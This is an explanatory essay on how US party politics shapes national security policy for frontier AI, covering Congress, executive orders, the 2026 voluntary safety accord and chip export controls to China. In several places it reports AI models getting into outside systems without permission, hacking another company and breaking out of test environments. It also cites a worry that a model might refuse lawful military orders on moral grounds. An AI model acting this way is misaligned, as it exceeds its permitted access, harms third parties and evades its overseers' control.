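# Party politics and US national security policy on frontier AI

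## How US security policy on frontier AI is made, and who holds power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. US national security policy on these models consists of the laws, presidential orders and informal agreements the federal government uses to try to prevent serious harm from them and to stay ahead of rivals, above all China, in building and using them. Republicans and Democrats disagree, both with each other and among themselves, about how much of this work the government should do itself.

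The most concrete danger so far is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to selected customers because of its apparent ability to get past ordinary cybersecurity and break into banks and government agencies, according to the Associated Press article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that by September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had opened an investigation into OpenAI because its AI system had hacked into another AI company on its own. Another worry is that AI could supply the expertise needed to make weapons of mass destruction. Making a pathogen or a nerve agent takes trained people, and a model that tutors biology students might also talk an amateur through the hard steps. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, named both cyberattack and biological risk in a November letter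 on what the next Senate leader should tackle.

Members of Congress have opposite worries about military advantage. The Associated Press reported that at a House roundtable in April, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned the same meeting that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on the main security problems.

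### Who decides

The president acts mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and take effect without a vote. An order can use only powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress already grants, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. For AI, an important source of such power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production and demand information for national defense.

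Export controls are the other large presidential tool. These federal rules ban the sale of a good or technology to foreign buyers or require a license from the Commerce Department. They matter for AI because training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply, and the leading maker of those chips, Nvidia, is American. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, although none had shipped by then. None of this required a vote in Congress. The figures became public in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records.

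Congress writes laws, controls federal spending and questions officials. It does most of this work in committees, and several share responsibility for AI. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees deal with technology and research agencies, the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees with export controls, and the Armed Services committees with the military. A committee chair controls the agenda, decides which bills reach a vote and usually has subpoena power, according to The Rio Times article *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026).

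A bill that leaves committee still needs floor time. The Speaker and the majority party largely control which bills come up in the House, and the majority leader largely controls which come up in the Senate. Most bills in the Senate also need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority drags out debate. A senator can try to pass a bill faster by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks the request. The president can veto any bill that both chambers pass, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

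These hurdles are why Congress puts so much AI policy in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats the NDAA as a bill that has to pass, so it can include measures that would never get a week of Senate floor time on their own. But a few negotiators settle the final text, and they can drop a provision as quietly as they added it. Even a veto may not stop the bill. Trump vetoed the NDAA for fiscal 2021, but both chambers overrode him, and the resulting law included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a federal program to coordinate AI research.

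### Why a bill with broad support can go nowhere

Politicians use "bipartisan" loosely. The word is more useful when reserved for measures that substantial numbers in both parties support, as shown by votes or cosponsors. One member backing the other party's bill is not enough. A bill about energy permits and data centers easily meets this test. The Senate advanced it by 73 to 25 on November 9, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats in the chamber, that total required at least 26 Republicans and 20 Democrats. The same law firm counts 11 cosponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of frontier models. This is an early sign of support, but from a small share of the House's 435 members.

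A bill can win committee approval and still never get a floor vote. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. It got no floor vote that year, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, controlled the schedule. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have since proposed a faster route to the floor for qualifying bipartisan bills that a committee has approved. The route would help those bills get a vote, but passing them would take a two-thirds majority, which is more than it takes to overcome a filibuster.

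Some critics blame secrecy instead. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) list bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data that failed while Schumer led the Senate, despite support in both parties. Schumer said Republicans had walked away from negotiations, but Hickok and Rotenberg respond that his private briefings left the press and public unable to see why the bills mattered. Secrecy may have contributed, but it can't be the only cause, since the antitrust bill failed even though it went through an open committee vote.

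The House offered a clearer example in September 2026, when Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that several AI bills had enough support to pass, including a bipartisan one on guardrails for models. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said. That same week, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, as Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation*. Johnson preferred that Trump call the AI executives to a meeting. Beyer may have been right about the votes, but a count by a bill's supporters is weaker evidence than a recorded vote. House members can force a vote without the Speaker if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but this seldom works because members of the majority who sign one defy their own leaders.

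### Degrees of state control

State control here means government power over AI developers, and its lightest form is voluntary testing. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The companies hold the power under such an arrangement because they decide what an auditor sees and no official can punish them if they stop taking part.

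Mandatory testing and reporting take that choice away from developers. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would make developers report AI incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. In pre-deployment review, government examiners look at a model before its developer releases it. Congress would normally have to create duties like these by statute, and an agency would then enforce them. A president acting alone can impose some of them by using the Defense Production Act to demand information.

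Under licensing, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model, so an agency could block the model by not acting. The Commerce Department's current licenses concern sales abroad. A plan from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, comes close to domestic licensing. According to Crowell & Moring, which cites news reports, the plan would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design more capable AI systems, until federal guardrails exist, and would impose criminal penalties for deploying unauthorized systems. The agency that issued the permits would hold the power, but Congress would first have to create that agency or give the job to an existing one.

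Compulsory orders apply to a particular company and a particular system. Obernolte's bill would also allow these, by letting the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security, who could order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Because the president can fire both secretaries, either bill would in effect give the power to the White House, whoever occupied it, which presents Democrats with an awkward choice while Trump is president.

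An equity stake makes the government a part owner. In August 2025 the Trump administration took roughly a tenth of Intel, the chipmaker, largely by converting grants that Congress had already approved, so it needed no new vote. At a House hearing, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, compared such deals to the conduct of the Chinese Communist Party (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). How much control a stake brings depends on its terms. The government agreed not to take a board seat at Intel, and a passive shareholding restrains a company far less than an order to switch off its best model. The degrees at this end of the scale are therefore ranked by ownership, which only roughly matches daily control.

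Nationalization, in which the government owns or runs the developers, is the strongest form of government control. A president almost certainly could not do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills without Congress's approval, even during the Korean War. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Congress would therefore have to authorize the takeover and fund it. Afterwards the executive branch would probably run the enterprise from day to day, with Congress limited to setting its budget and overseeing it.

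### From the 2021 commission to the 2024 roadmap

Washington saw AI as a security problem before today's chatbots existed. Congress used the NDAA for fiscal 2019 to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Its recommendations included keeping American chipmaking two generations ahead of China's and raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year.

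President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the largest models, initially those above 10^26 computing operations, to report to the Commerce Department on the training, their protections against theft and the results of safety tests. The order singled out models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. Commerce proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. He could do so without Congress because Biden had imposed the requirements by executive order rather than through new legislation.

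The Senate moved more slowly. Schumer formed a working group with one other Democrat and two Republicans and held nine closed forums with technology executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024 the group published a "roadmap" that adopted the 2021 commission's target of $32 billion a year. (Some news accounts, including the Associated Press's, give the figure as $32 billion over three years.) The roadmap made recommendations to committees, but the Associated Press reports "little follow up." Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, explained such inaction by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

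### The 2026 midterms and divided government

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They flipped nine Republican Senate seats, the most in one election since 1958, and will hold the Senate 56 to 44 (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). In the House, they won at least 260 seats to the Republicans' 173, CBS News projected after a Minnesota recount ended on December 3 (*After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12 (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026). The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Hakeem Jeffries of New York in line to be Speaker.

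With a House majority of that size, Jeffries will be able to lose about 40 of his own members and still pass a bill. Johnson's majority was so thin that during 2026 two Democrats saved his agenda for the week on a routine procedural vote, according to *Democrats are promising a big agenda. Their unity is already being tested* (Boston 25 News).

Democrats need Republican votes to turn most bills into law. In the Senate, they need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto," but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals," NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Schumer has named reconciliation as one way to act without Republicans, Smith and Worcester (2026)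 report in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules limit it to provisions that genuinely concern taxes and spending. A grant program for AI safety research might qualify, but a requirement to test models almost certainly would not. Trump could also veto a reconciliation bill.

Democrats' largest immediate gain is in oversight. In August 2026, while still in the minority, they could only ask AI chief executives to testify under oath, because only the majority could compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Jim Himes of Connecticut, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has already said that the committee will look into how Nvidia's best chips reached China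 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A subpoena cannot by itself make a resisting administration hand over documents. The Senate majority also gives Democrats power over appointments, since any new commerce secretary, the official in charge of chip licenses, would need Democratic votes.

Because many committees share responsibility for AI, some Democrats want a new one devoted to it. Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate leader to consider a select committee on AI, a special Senate panel with its own powers and resources. Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, backed a joint committee with members from both chambers and both parties, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Van Hollen lost the leadership race to Schumer on December 1 by 38 votes to 12. Schumer had not said whether he supported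 a new committee.

Current and incoming committee chairs have been unenthusiastic about the idea. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is to chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics," and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his and other committees "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. The House could create such a panel in the rules package it adopts in January. Van Hollen said his joint committee would leave legislative work to the existing committees. That might reassure the chairs, but they would still decide which AI bills got a vote.

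That leaves the bills Trump most needs. Each year the two parties have to agree on 12 spending bills and the annual defense bill, the NDAA. In early December 2026 the outgoing Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and both Johnson and Jeffries had voiced support for adding chip export restrictions to it, Lau and colleagues report. Democrats will have the greater influence over the next one, which the House Armed Services Committee will draft in 2027, probably with Adam Smith of Washington as chair.

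## The case for racing ahead under voluntary oversight

Trump can veto whatever the next Congress passes on AI, so any deal has to start from his position. He wants American companies to build AI faster than Chinese ones and to take charge of safety themselves. Federal agencies may examine a model before release if its developer agrees. The administration set out its reasons for speed in July 2025 and added the voluntary checks in June and September 2026.

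### Why the White House puts speed first

The fullest version of the argument is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, signed it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. On its opening page, Trump calls holding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The reason, according to the introduction, is that whoever "has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military benefits.

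An AI ecosystem includes the models, chips, data centers, the businesses that build products on the models and the foreign governments that buy those products. A country that has built its hospitals and ministries around either American or Chinese systems will find it expensive to switch to the other. The armed forces buy from the same companies that build the best models, so anything that slows those companies also slows the Pentagon. In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

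The White House also assumes that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does. "We believe we're in an AI race," Sacks said when the plan came out, according to AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025). Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) recounts that Trump argued in September 2026 that slowing down would leave the country behind China. His approval of chip sales to China is in tension with that argument. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, thinks the country that gets there first can also deal better with the dangers. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

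Clayton's point is the best part of the case. In the plan's chapter on security risks, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House says the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The country that first builds a model good at hacking has time to fix the holes in its own banks and power grids before a rival has anything similar, but this helps only if someone uses the time to find and repair them. Anthropic was doing roughly this when it let banks and other selected partners use Mythos first, and in June it added another 150 organizations, Fortune (2026) reported.

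The last step in the argument is that American rules bind OpenAI and Google but not a laboratory in Beijing, so they hold back only the country in the lead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also said that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents," presumably because a large company can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. The White House quoted the remark about incumbents in its plan and concluded that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." Free-market groups agreed, and in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* the R Street Institute welcomed the move away from what it called Biden's "fear-based, over-regulatory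 vision."

The race argument is strong against slow licensing but much weaker against a quick test before release. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a new law makes them wait 30 days before each release. If their engineers keep working on the next model during the wait, every release comes out 30 days later, so the lead drops to about five months and stays there. A law that required permission before training each model would do more damage, because each wait would also delay the start of the next model. The military would lose little from a short review before release, since the government would be among the first outsiders to use the model.

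The plan contains some support for the other side. The White House compares the AI race to the space race, which the federal government ran and largely paid for. That precedent supports urgency, but it is weak evidence that companies do best when left alone. The White House also concedes, in the text that AGORA reproduces, that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to use AI in defense work where lives are at stake. Some safety research would therefore help the military adopt AI sooner.

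### Thirty days' access under the June 2026 order

An earlier draft of Trump's executive order on AI asked developers for 90 days' access to their advanced models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, cut the period to 30 days.

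The process begins with a classified test of how well a model can hack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which the developer and the government can choose together. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public may have to wait longer.

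A developer can decline to take part. The order adds that the relevant section does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Congress could still require one, and the president keeps whatever powers other laws give him. The administration has used compulsion at least once. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, the Congressional Research Service noted in July. Knowing this, a developer might cooperate to stay on good terms with the government, or show officials as little as possible.

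Even if companies cooperated fully, the order would miss some dangers. The test measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never be covered. Trump also provided no new money. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it.

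Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. A BGR note by a former counsel to Vance called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point." The order restores part of what Trump scrapped in January 2025 by again giving the government a way to look at powerful models early, though it asks developers for access instead of requiring them to report their test results, as Biden had.

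### What six companies promised in September

On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

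Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The monitoring is meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from breaking into other people's systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

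The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits, at least until the signatories agree on the common standards they promised to work on. The accord also states no penalty for a company that breaks its word. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

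Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start." The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) leaves room for both views: as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

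A company that ignored the accord might still face a penalty under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, and it has long used this power against firms that broke their published privacy promises. It might try the same against a company that signed the accord and skipped the audits. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps run the president's new AI task force.

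### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Clayton leads it with Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

The task force's name is misleading. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but on September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The task force therefore covers existing AI as well as future systems.

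The Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI and advise the president. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how companies and others report AI breaches and hacks, and how agencies could better use their existing powers to respond. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027, about four weeks after Democrats take over Congress.

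Trump has not presented the group as a regulator, and his announcement gave it no power to block a model. The report could still matter if it recommended new laws, because Republicans who now defer to Trump could vote for them without defying him. Clayton has hinted at some concern, saying that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it," according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

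### Which Republicans agree

Speaker Johnson both shares Trump's view and defers to him. The companies "can self-police," he said on September 15, and a moratorium on AI development would mean that "we will lose our edge to China," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But a moratorium is easier to argue against than Obernolte's bill, the broadest of the bipartisan safety measures in the House, which would let development continue unless a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Johnson also told the Associated Press that legislatures have a reflex to cover things with "red tape and hyper regulation."

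John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, accepts that the US is in a race but has said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming "our ability to stay ahead in the AI race." He was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that builds on one the two got through committee in the previous Congress. They had not released the text by mid-September. Thune himself was unsure that the bill would advance, and he loses control of the Senate schedule in January.

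Cruz is harder to classify, because his support for some federal law doesn't put him close to the Democrats. He was helping with the Thune–Klobuchar bill, and his Commerce Committee was preparing for a possible markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. But he told Roll Call that the question was whether the two parties could agree. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, had already rejected a light-touch approach and wanted independent testing.

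Other Republican senators wanted more oversight than Trump did. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected Trump's description of the AI scare as a "hoax." He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, with consequences for companies that broke them, and thought Congress could then write some of the rules into law. Hawley has gone further, joining Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Hawley praised the administration's informal work but wanted "a little more process around it." John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a measure requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

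Outside Congress, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and expressed some of the same views. Bannon called the moment "a hinge in history," the Associated Press reported. These breaks with Trump don't yet amount to a rival Republican position. Several senators said their party lunch on September 15 had not covered AI regulation in any depth, which suggests that many Republicans had not yet formed a view.

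### Whether voluntary terms can work

Critics object that voluntary terms bind no one. The Congressional Research Service warned that the June order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. For example, an auditor without a clearance can't compare a model's hacking skills with classified information about weaknesses in military networks.

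Self-policing also has a poor recent record. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls are meant to prevent this. The accord would improve them by adding an outside auditor and a board committee, but the committee's members would still owe their legal duties to the company.

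Defenders reply that companies have their own reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." The argument is fairly convincing when the customer bears the harm, since a bank will drop a model that leaks its data. It is less so when a model attacks a stranger's computers, because the victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

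Trump replies that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would help against criminals who misuse a model. But the main federal hacking law generally requires that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, and prosecutors may struggle to find such a person when a model breaks out of a test on its own.

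Voluntary terms are quick to set up. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the access framework, while Biden's Commerce Department never finished its compulsory reporting rule. Voluntary terms can also help prepare for a law, since agencies that have already tested several models will know what a compulsory test should measure.

Gottheimer would keep the short review but make it compulsory. On November 10, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill under which the NSA would examine the most powerful models before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, and developers could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Even with the extension, the wait would be shorter than the 90 days in the draft that Trump rejected. More significantly, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before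 releasing the model.

### Why the companies' own requests matter

In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for greater government oversight. Their requests are awkward for the White House because regulation would supposedly cripple their companies. Rahm Emanuel, who was Barack Obama's chief of staff after the financial crisis, told the Associated Press that he had never had an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation before.

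Vance suspects the motives of AI companies that ask for regulation. He said their request might be a "Trojan Horse," according to Salon. He later warned of "regulatory capture," in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, in an interview published as Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026). He wants to hold the companies accountable instead. In another interview, he compared the alarm over AI to the panic over COVID-19 and worried that too much regulation might shield developers from responsibility, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). But in September he called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

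The suspicion is reasonable, since a license that costs millions of dollars would suit OpenAI better than a start-up. But this is an argument for writing the rules carefully. Congress could apply them only to the few developers with the largest models, and could refuse to give companies immunity from lawsuits just for passing a test.

Vance also told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Johnson has similarly said that companies should slow down if they want to. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to American rivals as well as Chinese ones, so it has a good reason to ask for a rule that covers everyone. The advice also conflicts with the race argument. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all slowed down by choice, the United States would lose as much ground to China as if Congress had ordered them to.

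## The case for keeping advanced chips from China, and how Congress has voted on it

Many Republicans agree with Trump that the United States is racing China, but they object to his December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there because they don't want to equip a rival. Most Democrats agree with them. In recorded votes, large bipartisan majorities have backed limits on China's access to chips. No bill on testing American models has had a comparable vote. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the fiscal 2027 NDAA but had not released the final text.

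### Why chips are the target

Training a frontier model can use tens of thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model requires additional chips, because every answer uses computing time. The number of chips a country has therefore limits both how good its models are and how many copies can work at once. A Chinese laboratory with too few chips might train an excellent hacking model but have enough to run it against only ten targets instead of ten thousand.

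The United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips because only a few companies make the best ones, and nearly all of them are American or based in friendly places. Nvidia and AMD design the chips. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, using machines from ASML, the only company that makes the equipment for printing the finest circuits, which is Dutch. China's Huawei also designs AI chips, but export rules keep ASML's best machines out of China, so Huawei's suppliers produce fewer working chips and discard more defective ones.

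The controls are meant to keep China behind in AI for as long as possible. Few supporters claim that they will stop it from building powerful AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which is some evidence that shortages hurt. Months later DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the leading American ones, which it said it had trained on H800s, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. Clever engineering can evidently make up for some missing hardware, but the same engineers would presumably have done better with more and faster chips. DeepSeek's success therefore suggests that the controls hold China back, but less than their supporters hoped.

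### Who supports the controls

China hawks lead the effort in both chambers to keep advanced chips from China. They are politicians of either party who treat China as the main threat and favor restrictive measures against it. The Republicans among them usually argue first from military competition. Jim Banks of Indiana, who sponsors the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, said the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority," according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a statement from his office. The statement also describes the bill as writing Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, so a Republican can support it without openly opposing the president.

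Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, direct much of their criticism at Nvidia. Moolenaar said the company had shown "a pattern of disregard for national security" that endangered America's lead, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar complaint when Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified there on December 3. "Profit will never come before patriotism," Scott said, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

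Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, told the same hearing that she had not met a single American in either party who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States. She said the main questions were how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that." Schumer wants to know how the administration "allowed this disaster with Nvidia to occur," according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, had held a news conference in September about Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

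Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has pointed to Nvidia's reported $25 million gift toward the White House ballroom. He says the gift came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The timing gives Democrats a reason to investigate but does not show that the gift influenced the decision.

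Republicans and Democrats can vote for the same chip bills without agreeing on what should follow. A member who worries mainly about the Chinese military may be satisfied once chip sales to China stop. Warren, who sees a wider problem, told the Associated Press that Huang's actions showed why Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation," and she treats Nvidia as proof that technology billionaires can't police themselves. Banks can reject that conclusion and still want to keep every advanced chip out of China.

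### The case for selling

Nvidia and some officials argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Developers write software for a particular maker's chips, usually Nvidia's, and a Chinese company that can buy those chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. If Chinese companies have to switch, Huawei gains customers whose experience helps it improve its products, which it can then sell in other countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that leaving the Chinese market would hand China 40 to 60 percent of the world and that the United States would never win it back.

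Sales also help pay for research, a former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against all three bills now in the defense package. He compares them with a measure he voted for in 1998, which used that year's NDAA to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He thinks chip controls are already having the same effect, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

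The growth is evidence that China is building an alternative, but it doesn't show that American controls caused all of it. Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia was then allowed to sell them, so the government is unlikely to let those companies become dependent on American chips. It could instead have companies buy enough Nvidia chips to fill the gap until Huawei catches up, which would give China the extra computing power without the dependence.

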